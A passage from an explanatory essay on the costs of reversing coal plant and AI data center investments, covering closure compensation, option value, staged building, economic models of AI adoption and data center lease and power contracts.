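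PLN's $3.8 billion is hard to reconcile with the owners' agreement to a shorter contract, and critics dispute the government's explanation. Indonesia requires miners to sell coal to domestic power plants below the market price, which makes coal power look cheap. PLN's contracts often require it to pay for plants even when it doesn't need their electricity, and Java has had too much generating capacity for years. In Mongabay's *Indonesia backs away from coal exit test case* (2026), a Jakarta think tank says the high cost of early closure is largely self-inflicted. It estimates that closing coal plants across PLN's system would cost $27.5 billion through 2050 but save $61.3 billion in subsidies and health costs. PLN would pay the closure costs directly, while the savings would be spread across the public.

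A carbon tax might not have closed the plant either. Tata Mustasya, who runs the Indonesian nonprofit SUSTAIN, argues that the tax would make coal plants cheaper to retire by reducing their value. Srivastav and Zaehringer point out that long-term contracts can block this effect, because PLN pays the tax if the contract lets the owner add its costs to the price it charges PLN. They cite evidence from India that plants with long contracts respond much less to carbon costs than plants selling on the open market.

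In 2022, the Just Energy Transition Partnership, which was behind the plan, promised Indonesia $20 billion from rich countries and private lenders. By June 2026 it had closed no coal plants, according to *The broken promise of coal transition finance* (Daley and Lawrie, 2026). Two months later, a deputy minister said Indonesia would phase out its coal plants in stages (Antara News, *RI phasing out coal plants to ensure industrial stability*, 2026).

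### The price across 43 countries

The broadest study of these payments is by Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*. They found 43 countries that had promised to end coal power by a set date. They then searched laws, budgets and official plans for public money meant for affected workers, companies and regions, and asked experts to point out any cases they had missed. They found compensation policies in 24 countries, including South Africa, which had no phase-out date.

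The total was $209 billion (range $163–258 billion), including $66 billion for Germany, $55 billion for Indonesia and $43 billion for Vietnam. Excluding the international partnerships, which had not divided up their money, 65% was for regional development, 23% for coal companies and 6% for unemployment benefits and retraining. Only four countries set aside money directly for coal workers, although public discussion of these policies often focuses on them.

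Nacke and colleagues also estimated the emissions that each pledge would avoid. They compared a future in which plants retire at the usual age for their country with one in which any plants still running on the pledged date close then. On average, governments offered $37.50 for each tonne of CO2 avoided. That is within the range of recent European carbon prices and slightly above the $30 average that Erickson and colleagues calculated for unlocking coal, although their figure covers different costs. At $37.50 a tonne, closing a plant ten years early would cost about $1.9 billion if it emits 5 million tonnes a year.

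Indonesia and Vietnam are well above this average. They account for $98 billion and 1.1 billion tonnes of avoided emissions, or about $90 a tonne, compared with about $22 for the other countries with pledges. Younger plants probably explain part of the difference, and the way the researchers counted the money explains another part. Donors had committed only $16 billion of the $98 billion, and the rest is an estimate of what they might provide if the partnerships continue. Counting only committed money would lower the two countries' price to about $15 a tonne and the worldwide total to about $127 billion.

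Countries that planned to avoid more emissions generally offered more compensation. This remained true when Nacke and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as the size of the coal industry and access to international funding, though they compared only 39 countries. Every country with a large coal fleet and a relatively ambitious pledge had a compensation policy.

That is good evidence that governments expect to have to pay for ambitious phase-outs. It is weaker evidence for the suggestion in the paper's title that payment is necessary. The study measures promises rather than closures, and some countries may have made their pledges partly to obtain the money. Twenty countries with pledges offered no compensation, mostly because they had little coal to close.

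Countries that make pledges are also not typical. Jewell and colleagues found in 2019 that members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments committed to ending coal power, tended to be wealthy, to use and mine little coal, and to have older plants. The compensation policies that Nacke and colleagues studied cover only about 16% of the world's coal capacity. Extending similar payments to China and India would cost about $2.4 trillion to meet a 2°C target, but nobody has tested whether $37.50 a tonne would be enough there.

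### When customers pay for a closed plant

Many American electricity customers pay for early closures through their bills. In states with monopoly utilities, a regulator decides which plants a company may build and what it may charge. Customers gradually repay the cost of each approved plant, plus a return to the company on the unpaid balance. If the plant closes early, they usually still have to pay off that balance, though they no longer pay for the plant's coal.

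Wisconsin Watch found in December 2025 that Wisconsin utility customers owe nearly $1 billion on coal plants that have closed or will close soon. One of them, Pleasant Prairie, opened in 1980 and closed in 2018 because it had become too expensive to run. Customers will pay for it until 2039. About $500 million was still outstanding at the end of 2024, and the utility earns a return of nearly 10%.

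Closing the plant may still have been the right decision. Its owner, We Energies, estimates that the closure saved $2.5 billion, mainly in operating costs and future investment. Customers would have owed the construction debt whether the plant ran or not. The dispute is about how much profit the company should earn on the closed plant.

A form of refinancing called securitization can reduce that cost. The utility sells bonds to investors, uses the money to recover its investment at once, and adds a charge to customers' bills to repay the bonds. State law makes the charge very hard to avoid, so investors accept a lower interest rate than the utility's usual return.

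If customers owe $500 million over 15 years at 9.8%, they pay about $65 million a year. With 5% bonds, they would pay $48 million a year, saving about $250 million in total. The real saving would normally be smaller, because utilities already finance part of their plants with cheaper debt. The utility would get its money back but lose years of profit, so it may refuse.

Wisconsin lets utilities refinance only a plant's pollution-control equipment, under *2003 Wisconsin Act 152* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2003). In 2020 the state's regulator approved bonds for $100 million of the Pleasant Prairie plant's costs, saving customers about $40 million, according to *Ratepayers Protected and Air Quality Improved* (Cowles, 2020). We Energies later declined to do the same for its Oak Creek plant, although doing so would have saved $117.5 million. In Michigan, where utilities can refinance a whole plant,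 Consumers Energy saved customers more than $120 million by refinancing two coal units that closed in 2023.

Guaranteed repayment makes owners less likely to fight a closure, but it also makes them less careful about what they build. We Energies spent nearly $1 billion on Oak Creek in 2011 to keep it running another 30 years. It now plans to close the plant's old coal units in 2026, with $650 million unpaid. The company says most of that debt is for pollution controls that regulators required, but it could have closed the units instead of upgrading them, and it would have considered that more carefully if its shareholders had faced the loss.

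The same problem could arise if a data center closes before the utility has recovered the cost of the power plant built to supply it. Minnesota has barred utilities from passing such costs to other customers. Wisconsin had no similar law when Wisconsin Watch published its findings. At the time, We Energies was planning to add enough capacity to power more than 2 million homes, largely to serve two data center sites.

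### Claims by foreign investors

A foreign owner may be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty. These treaties let investors from one country take another country's government to private arbitrators, usually over seized property or unfair treatment. Arbitrators can award the market value of a lost investment, including the profits it was likely to earn. A government might therefore owe compensation for both the stranded investment and the stranded profit described earlier, even if its own laws required none.

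In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law banning coal power from 2030. RWE and Uniper, German companies whose Dutch plants had opened only a few years earlier, brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. RWE asked for about €1.4 billion. Both companies eventually withdrew their treaty claims, Uniper as a condition of its rescue by the German government during the energy crisis. A Dutch court had meanwhile rejected their claims under domestic law. The companies had ten years to adapt, and they had built their plants when stricter climate rules were already foreseeable.

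Paying some of the companies hurt by a phase-out can give others an argument for payment. Alberta agreed to pay a little over C$1 billion to three power companies for phasing out coal, but did not compensate the mines that supplied them. Westmoreland, an American mining company, brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A tribunal dismissed one version of the case in 2022 because the claimant had not owned the mines when Alberta made its decision.

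No tribunal ordered either government to pay for its coal phase-out in these claims. But a treaty can strengthen an owner's position before arbitrators decide anything, because defending a claim takes years and the government could owe a large sum. Vattenfall sought €1.4 billion from Germany in 2009 over environmental restrictions on its Moorburg coal plant. The parties settled, the authorities relaxed the plant's water rules, and a decade later Vattenfall accepted payment to close it.

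A government that ordered a foreign-owned data center to close could face similar claims. Its defense would be stronger if the original permit had an end date, because the owner would have had less reason to expect income after that date.

### Reopened plants and delayed closures

In 2022, after Russia sharply reduced gas deliveries to Germany, the German government allowed coal plants in reserve to return to the market. One was Uniper's Heyden plant, which had won a closure payment in the first auction. The grid operator had kept it in reserve because the local grid still needed it. The agreement that brought RWE's final coal exit forward from 2038 to 2030 also let the company run two lignite units for an extra 15 months.

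Most of this reversal was temporary. German coal generation rose in 2022 but fell in 2023 to its lowest level in decades. When the emergency permission expired in March 2024, RWE and LEAG closed seven lignite units. The reserve gave Germany time to replace Russian gas, and a fixed end date kept the emergency from justifying the plants indefinitely.

The United States has used emergency powers differently. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered Michigan's J.H. Campbell plant to stay open just before its planned retirement. Each order can last only 90 days, but the department has kept issuing new ones. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that there was no emergency under the law. The department asked for a rehearing and issued its seventh order in November, according to *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026).

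Environmental groups put the extra cost of keeping the Michigan coal plant open at more than $600,000 a day. They oppose the Department of Energy's orders, but their estimate looks reasonable. It comes to about $324 million over the roughly 540 days since the first order, and the owner says it has spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). That is more than twice what the same company's customers saved from the refinancing of its two other coal units.

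The department says these plants prevent blackouts, but the environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell was needed to prevent any. The department has continued to issue orders elsewhere, including in Indiana in August (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026). On November 30 it stopped a closure in Florida, again citing blackout risks (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, 2026).

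Utilities have also delayed closures without federal orders. In 2025, Georgia's regulator approved Georgia Power's plan to keep coal units at two of its plants, Bowen and Scherer, running into the 2030s. The company had expected to retire them by 2028. It cited rapid growth in electricity demand, mostly from data centers.

This delay is more worrying than Germany's because it has no clear end. A gas shortage ends when new supplies arrive, but a data center may need power for decades. If a utility keeps a coal plant open until it has replaced the capacity, and new data centers use each replacement as soon as it opens, the utility may keep postponing the closure. A government could prevent this by requiring large new customers to provide enough new supply before a utility can rely on a retiring plant to serve them.

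### Why some exits were easier

Having a substitute for coal made the greatest difference in retiring plants. Britain could use gas and wind, and Ontario replaced coal with gas and nuclear power. Coal supplied about a quarter of Ontario's electricity in the early 2000s and none by 2014. But the World Resources Institute warns that the substitute can itself become a problem. Ontario contracted for more than 9,000 MW of gas plants, many of which should last about 30 years. A company leaving an AI supplier could make a similar mistake by signing an equally restrictive contract with another.

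Old plants were usually cheaper to close, mainly because they had less future income to lose. Moorburg and Bocamina II both closed within about ten years of opening because their owners saw better options. Cirebon-1 was only slightly older, but its contract protected its income until 2042. The length of a data center's customer contracts may be a better guide to the cost of closing it early than the age of its building.

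Having few owners made agreements simpler but not necessarily cheaper. Ontario's government owned the company that ran its coal plants, so it could order them to close, and the company wrote off their remaining value. Alberta negotiated with three companies and Chile with four. When there are so few private owners, each knows the government cannot easily reach its goal without their cooperation. A few companies own much of the computing capacity for AI, so a government would probably have to negotiate closures rather than hold auctions. LEAG's formula, under which lost profits are calculated at closure, would be safer than a price based on today's forecasts.

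Payment seems to matter most where plants are still profitable and much of a region depends on them. Britain closed its plants without such payments because they were old and losing money. Indonesia's experience suggests that compensating owners is not enough if the electricity buyer also expects a loss.

### Whether payment encourages more building

Compensation can encourage the investments that a government later has to buy out. Suppose a company expects a new plant to make a $150 million profit, but sees a 50% chance that the government will close it early and cause a $400 million loss. The expected loss from early closure is $200 million, so the company doesn't build. If the government promises to cover the loss, the company builds, and taxpayers face an expected bill of $200 million for a plant that would not otherwise exist.

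Cirebon's owners illustrate this concern. A consortium that included the same companies opened a second, 1,000 MW coal plant nearby in 2023, while the Asian Development Bank was preparing to help retire the first. NGO Forum on ADB's *ADB ETM Pilot Withdrawn* argues that such deals reward companies that are still expanding coal power, and calls for future schemes to exclude them. Construction of the second plant began years before the retirement plan, and there is no evidence that the owners built it in the hope of a payment, but the deal did nothing to discourage them from building a third.

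Nacke and colleagues note that compensation could encourage or discourage new coal plants, depending on whether governments and companies expect to receive it or pay it. A large payment in one country may also raise the price of closing plants elsewhere. After Germany agreed to pay for lignite closures, an owner in another country could reasonably ask for as much.

If a profitable plant stays open for ten more years because nobody will compensate its owner, the public may lose more from its emissions than the payment would have cost. A strict rule against compensation is most useful before construction, when it can still prevent the investment. Once the plant is built, the rule mostly affects who bears the loss, and it may make the owner resist closure more strongly.

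A government can offer limited compensation for existing plants, reduce the offer each year, and announce that plants approved after a certain date will get nothing. Germany's auctions combined a falling offer with the threat of closure without compensation. The Dutch court ruling suggests that refusing to pay can survive a legal challenge if owners had fair warning and enough time to adapt.

Such a rule would be more useful for AI than it was for coal, because companies have not yet built most of the data centers they are planning. It would also be hard to make believable, because investors know that a future government might pay the owners anyway if the sites became important to pension funds, local budgets or national security.

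## What the ability to turn back is worth before investing

Before construction starts, an investor can still wait, build less or choose a design that is easier to give up. Each of these has an option value, and the investor pays for it to avoid getting stuck with a plant. Keeping a coal plant open also has an option value for an owner who hopes prices will recover and pays to avoid giving it up too soon.

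### A worked example

Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million. The site will return $180 million if demand for AI is strong and $40 million if it is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average return is $110 million, so building now is worth $10 million.

A more adaptable design might let the company recover $70 million in the bad case instead of $40 million, perhaps because another business could use the building. The bad case has a 50% chance of happening, so the extra $30 million is worth $15 million on average, and the company should pay up to that much more for this design.

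The company could also wait until it knows what demand will be, and build only if demand is strong. It would then have a 50% chance of making $80 million and would otherwise lose nothing.

| Choice | Profit if demand is strong ($ million) | Profit if demand is weak ($ million) | Average ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build the ordinary design now | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Build the adaptable design now, at no extra cost | 80 | −30 | 25 |
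| Wait, if delay is free | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Waiting is worth $30 million more than building the ordinary design now, so it is the better choice unless the delay costs more than that. All of the gain comes from losing less when demand is weak.

### Why the average return is not enough

Two papers from 1974 established this idea in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy would generally place some restrictions on developments that would permanently damage the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Such a planner would build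 at once in the example because the average return is $110 million.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the calculation in a form that amounts to:

**option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning**

In the example, that is $40 million − $10 million, or $30 million.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to business investment. In one of their examples, a firm must decide whether to build a factory just before the price of its product permanently rises or falls. The chance to invest is like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds immediately uses up its option.

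Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that the environmental and business versions of option value measure different things, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. The environmental version, often called quasi-option value, measures what new information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The business version, from Dixit and Pindyck, measures the net gain from waiting.

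In the example, Dixit and Pindyck's option value and the quasi-option value are both $30 million when delay is free. But if staying out of the market cost the company $35 million, waiting would be worth only $5 million, less than building now. The option value would fall to zero, while the quasi-option value would still be $30 million. A planner who waited because of the $30 million, without subtracting the cost of delay, would make the wrong choice.

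### When waiting pays

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the basic rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

If the company could sell the site for the full $100 million, it would lose nothing by building now even if demand turned out to be weak, so it would have no reason to wait. If weak demand still returned $105 million, the company would build regardless of what it learned. If a year's delay had only a 50% chance of revealing demand, waiting would be worth $25 million instead of $40 million. Waiting therefore has option value only if the investment is hard to reverse and the company expects to learn something that could change its decision.

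Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the two possible returns were $220 million and zero, the average would still be $110 million and building now would still be worth $10 million, but waiting would be worth $60 million. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, also finds that waiting becomes more valuable as uncertainty about future AI systems increases.

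*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less consumption in one year in return for more in another. Declining to invest can also be irreversible. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delay often gradually reduces the total benefit and sometimes means missing an important opportunity. A town that turns away a data center while it studies the effects may find that the developer has gone elsewhere.

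### The expandable parking garage

Engineers can often build part of a project and keep the option to add the rest. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) presents the standard example, a parking garage based loosely on the one at the Bluewater shopping center in England. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, de Neufville explains that the builders of the real garage used precast concrete so that they could make extra floors elsewhere and add them fairly quickly.

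In the example, the developer expects customers to need 750 spaces at first and another 750 over the next ten years. Each level holds 200 cars. A used space earns $10,000 a year, and every space costs $2,000 a year to operate, used or not. If the forecast is exactly right, the best design has six levels and is worth $6.24 million over 20 years, after discounting future income and costs at 12% a year.

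De Neufville and colleagues then ran 2,000 simulations in which demand could be up to 50% higher or lower than forecast. The average value of the six-level garage fell to $2.87 million. High and low demand were equally likely, but low demand reduced the garage's value more than high demand raised it, because a full garage can't earn anything from additional drivers, while the owner still has to pay for unused spaces when demand is low.

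They compared this with a four-level garage whose columns were strong enough to support more levels. The stronger columns added 5% to the initial construction cost, or about $0.7 million. The owner would add a level whenever demand exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| Result ($ million) | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, expandable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial construction cost | 22.74 | 14.48 |
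| Average value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Value in a very bad case | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Value in a very good case | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The expandable garage was worth $2.25 million more on average and lost about half as much in a very bad case. Simply building less did not achieve this, since a fixed five-level garage was worth $2.94 million, only slightly more than the six-level one.

However, the strong columns make it easier to expand the garage, not to remove it. In one scenario, it eventually has 1,800 spaces, 50% more than the fixed design. A data center with room for more halls could grow in the same way. Its developer can stop early if demand is disappointing, but if demand is strong, the community may end up with a larger site than it otherwise would. A town that wants to limit the site's final size, as well as start cautiously, has to set that limit separately.

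### Building AI sites in stages

The company in the worked example could build its data center in two halves, each costing $50 million and returning $90 million or $20 million. It would build the second half only if the first showed strong demand. The project would then make $80 million in the good case and lose $30 million in the bad one, for an average profit of $25 million. Building in stages usually costs more, but here it is more profitable on average than building everything at once as long as each half costs less than $60 million.

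Waiting is still better if demand will become clear without anyone building. But if the company can learn about demand only by serving customers, it needs to build a first stage to find out. De Neufville and colleagues add that later stages can use newer technology and fit customers' actual needs more closely. They cite a study in which launching communication satellites in stages raised the project's expected value by about 30%.

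Building in stages gives the company a choice only if it can still refuse to build the next stage. The company should decide in advance what conditions would justify going ahead, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends for waste repositories, and avoid ordering equipment for later stages until those conditions are met. For example, it might start a second hall only if customers have used 80% of the first for a year and the utility can supply more power without delaying a coal plant's closure.

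A developer should decide whether to build the next stage by what that stage would add. *AI for AI* (2026) models the construction of power supply for data centers, with demand growing in steps of 225 megawatts. More supply can reduce what existing plants earn, so a developer whose plants are very valuable as a group may still have no reason to build another. A successful first stage is therefore weak evidence that the second will be profitable.

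Several design choices could make it cheaper to stop or leave:

- **Modular halls.** If each hall has its own cooling and electrical equipment, the owner can close one when its chips are due for replacement and keep the others running.
- **General-purpose buildings.** A shell that suits ordinary computing, storage or light industry has more potential buyers than one designed around a particular generation of AI chips.
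- **Movable equipment.** Batteries, transformers and generators are easier to sell if a truck can take them to another site.
- **Shared power supply.** A power plant that can serve only one data center loses most of its value if that customer leaves. The OECD, in guidance on cost-benefit analysis, treats such single-use equipment as an irreversible investment, and gives fishing fleets as an example.

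These choices mostly help the owner, because a gas plant that finds a new customer will keep emitting. For the public, it may be better to supply the site from the existing grid or to require the plant to close when the data center does.

### Why irreversible harm favors slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the spread of AI through a whole economy. They model sectors that choose between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Sectors that have adopted it would then want to switch back, but some would be unable to. For example, schools might be unable to stop students from using language models even after learning that the models harm students' education.

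In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

**yearly gain from adopting > chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck**

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance of a disaster in the first year is therefore about 1%. If a sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology and would then lose $10 billion in a disaster, it should adopt the technology only if it gains more than $50 million a year. If the chance of getting stuck were 10%, a gain of $10 million a year would be enough.

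Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. After 20 such years, the estimated chance of a disaster ever happening falls from 20% to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. With damages of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being unable to turn back, full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

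Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage from misuse would exceed the benefits of continuing to use it. They assume that more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so protecting it matters more than a few years of earlier benefits. With smaller damages, faster growth favors faster adoption.

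The 60-year figure is sensitive to the assumed discount and growth rates. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future benefits and damages by 4% a year, and growth of 3.8% a year almost cancels that out. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology is worth about $71 today if growth is 2.6%, but $500 if it is 3.8%. A small change in either rate could therefore alter the recommended speed considerably. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution and say these values are highly uncertain.

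### Why reversible adoption can go faster

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about AI's harms at the same speed however widely they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that they recommend delay largely because of this assumption. Some harms may become apparent only when people use AI.

His model has two periods. The more widely people adopt AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each period but has a 35% chance of also causing damage of 30. On average, society would lose 0.5 per period, so it should avoid AI if it cannot learn anything. The best choice changes if it can learn:

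| How people learn about harm | Can they stop using AI? | Best adoption in the first period | Average total benefit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| They don't | Yes or no | None | 0 |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 6.0 |
| By using AI | No | About 46% | 1.0 |
| From a perfect laboratory test | Yes or no | None | 6.5 |

If adoption is reversible, society accepts an average loss of 0.5 in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. AI has a 65% chance of being safe, in which case society gains 10 in the second period. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption would lose 1 on average, so a partial trial is better. The perfect laboratory test is the best option because society can learn from it without risking any harm.

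Much therefore depends on where a harm would show up. Gans notes that laboratory tests already work well for drugs and many physical products, but may miss harms that depend on human behavior. For example, AI might make some students less motivated at first but give them better ways to learn in the long run, and a test before release could easily miss either effect.

Gans kept the same main conclusion in the version that *Economic Policy* published in 2025. Acemoglu and Lensman had already acknowledged that early adoption might help people learn, and had suggested trying AI in a few sectors. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* applies a similar compromise to individual companies. By running a pilot, a company gives up some immediate benefit but learns how AI works in its own organization without committing to full deployment. If a $5 million pilot could reveal which return the company in the worked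 example would get, running it first would be worth $35 million, far more than building now.

Gans's case for speed is weaker if harm appears slowly. In his model, people who adopt AI everywhere learn by the end of the first period whether it is harmful. But staff may take years to lose skills they no longer practice, and by then an organization could have few people left who can do the work. Stopping also doesn't repair harm already done, so Gans's "reversible" adoption may meet only the first of Bergen's two conditions.

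In both models, adoption itself does not make AI harder to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to reverse adoption, and Gans considers adoption that is either fully reversible or fully irreversible. In practice, more users, suppliers and lenders come to depend on a technology as it spreads. A country could adopt AI quickly because it seemed easy to reverse, then lose the ability to reverse it before learning whether AI was harmful.

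For this reason, Gans's argument is stronger for limited trials of AI services than for building data centers and power plants quickly. Researchers can study how an AI tutor affects students in a hundred schools without anyone building a new gas plant, and they can learn how much noise large data centers make from just a few of them. In a 2024 commentary, Gans also calls for institutional and infrastructure reforms to make AI adoption more reversible.

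His paper suggests keeping several kinds of AI under development, even if one dominates the market. He compares this with nuclear power, where military priorities influenced the choice of reactor designs at the expense of safer and more efficient options. If one kind of AI proved harmful, a government could much more easily order companies to stop using it if they had a workable substitute.

### When the option belongs to the public

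Companies do seem to take their own option value into account. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with investment decisions at Canadian copper mines. The theory explained both the size and timing of investments well, while the simpler rule of investing whenever the average profit is positive was inconsistent with the data.

But a company has little reason to pay for options that benefit other people. Suppose the adaptable data center costs $20 million more than the ordinary one but saves the owner only $15 million on average, so the owner rejects it. Suppose also that closing it early in the bad case would spare neighbors and customers $30 million of harm, or $15 million on average. The total benefit of $30 million exceeds the extra cost, but the owner will choose the adaptable design only if someone else pays at least $5 million of that cost.

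In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that ignore some of the damage adopt AI too soon and may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if it greatly harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose an annual tax equal to the expected damage to others, which depends partly on how likely a sector is to be unable to stop using AI after adopting it.

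With $10 billion of potential damage to others, a 1% annual chance of disaster and a 50% chance of getting stuck, the tax would be $50 million. Cutting the chance of getting stuck to 10% would reduce the tax to $10 million, giving companies a strong reason to keep a way out. But regulators would struggle to estimate these numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler policy, in which regulators keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

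### The case against paying for flexibility

Half the time, the company in the worked example would get no benefit from its adaptable design. Any insurance may go unused, but flexibility can also have drawbacks that do not appear in a construction budget.

Long commitments make projects cheaper to finance because lenders are more confident of being repaid. If an easy exit leads lenders to charge three percentage points more on an $80 million loan, the company pays an extra $2.4 million a year. Over ten years, that extra interest is worth about $16 million today at a discount rate of 8%, slightly more than the adaptable design could save. Some projects should therefore accept long commitments. But if a customer signs a 15-year contract and demand disappears after five years, the contract protects the lender by making the customer pay for something it no longer needs. The project still loses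 money, so the lower interest rate partly reflects a shift in who bears the risk.

Rivals may also gain from a company's delay. In the worked example, suppose a rival builds first and reduces the return on a later site from $180 million to $110 million, even if demand is strong. Waiting would then be worth only $5 million, so the company should build now. But society loses less than the company does, because the rival still serves the customers.

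If every company hurries for this reason, they can all take risks that each would prefer to avoid. A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, argues that without federal rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce what each company loses by waiting, though companies in other countries could still take advantage.

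An exit that would not work in practice can be worse than none because it makes a bad project look attractive. Suppose a site costs $100 million and is equally likely to return $140 million or $40 million, so it loses $10 million on average. If its owner wrongly believes it could recover $70 million in the bad case, the project appears to make $5 million, and the owner builds it. Government officials could make the same mistake if they approve a risky AI service because they believe they can switch it off, without checking whether anyone could take over the work. One precaution is to assume that an exit has no value until someone has tested it and set aside the money to use it.

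## Leases, power contracts and exit fees

Contracts determine who pays if demand for AI computing falls or a government restricts it. A single data center usually depends on several contracts. An AI company might rent computing power from a specialist firm, which leases the building from a developer, which borrowed the money to build it. The local utility has also built power lines to serve the site. If the AI company stops paying, the loss passes from one party to the next until it reaches one that can't pass it on.

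Woods (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, compares this with the American mortgage boom of the 2000s, when everyone involved believed that someone else would absorb the losses before they did. Woods accepts that AI companies' investments may be sound, but worries that the developer's rent, the lender's interest and the utility's revenue all depend on customers eventually paying enough for AI services.

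### Four kinds of contract

| Contract | Who commits to pay | Typical length | Cost of leaving early | Usual security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center lease | The company using the building | 10–20 years, sometimes 30 | Most or all of the remaining rent | Guarantee from a parent company or a richer partner |
| Take-or-pay computing contract | The company using the chips | A few years | Most or all of the remaining payments | Part of the price in advance |
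| Power purchase agreement | The company buying the electricity | 10–20 years | The fall in the value of the remaining electricity | Parent guarantee or bank letter of credit |
| Large-load tariff | The owner of the data center | 5–8 years or more after a build-up period | Exit fee | Guarantee, letter of credit or cash |

In a typical lease of a whole data center, the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the building. The landlord's lenders rely on that rent, so the tenant's finances matter a great deal to them. In August 2025 Fluidstack, a young computing company, signed ten-year agreements for space at a New York State site owned by TeraWulf. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations in return for the right to buy shares in TeraWulf. If Fluidstack fails, Google will bear much of the loss.

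A take-or-pay contract requires a customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. CoreWeave, the firm with $22.4 billion in OpenAI contracts, sells most of its computing this way. When it prepared to list its shares in 2025, its contracts lasted about four years on average, and customers typically paid 15–25% in advance. A firm that sells four-year contracts from a building it has leased for 15 years has to find new customers several times or pay the rent itself. Nvidia has taken on some of that risk by agreeing to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032.

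A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity at a set price. Microsoft's agreement to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island runs for 20 years. These contracts can be cheaper to leave than they look, because someone else will usually buy the electricity. Suppose a company has agreed to pay $60 per MWh for 876,000 MWh a year, the output of a 100 MW plant running constantly. If the market price is $45, the company can resell the power at a loss of about $13 million a year, a quarter of its $53 million bill. The plant keeps running either way, so the company's exit may not reduce emissions.

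The fourth kind, a large-load tariff, sets special electricity terms for very large customers such as data centers. It usually includes a minimum bill, which charges the customer for reserved capacity even if that capacity goes unused. Sadasivam's *Data centers are straining the grid* reports that more than 30 states have proposed or adopted measures to make such customers pay for the infrastructure they need. Several technology companies also promised in March 2026 to pay for their own power and grid connections, but the promise is voluntary and the White House has not created a way to enforce it.

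Utilities want these terms because a power line to a closed data center still has to be paid for. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* points out that if the data center's owner fails, the utility's other customers may have to pay. Unlike landlords and lenders, households that buy electricity from the same utility did not choose to take a risk on AI and cannot charge for it.

### Meta's four-year lease on Hyperion

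Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is, on paper, unusually easy to leave. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to spend about $27 billion on the campus's buildings, power equipment and cooling. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the rest. Meta will rent the whole campus, but its first lease lasts only four years, close to the life of one set of chips, with options to extend.

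The venture raised most of the money by selling bonds that run until 2049. Bond investors would not normally lend for that long against four years of rent, so Meta gave a residual-value guarantee. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease during the first 16 years of operation, and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap.

The table uses invented figures to show how such a guarantee works. It assumes that the guaranteed value falls as the venture repays its debt, and that demand for AI computing collapses before Meta leaves.

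| Meta leaves after | Guaranteed value ($ billion) | Market value ($ billion) | Meta pays ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 4 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Year 8 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Year 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Year 16 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Year 20 | None | 2 | 0 |

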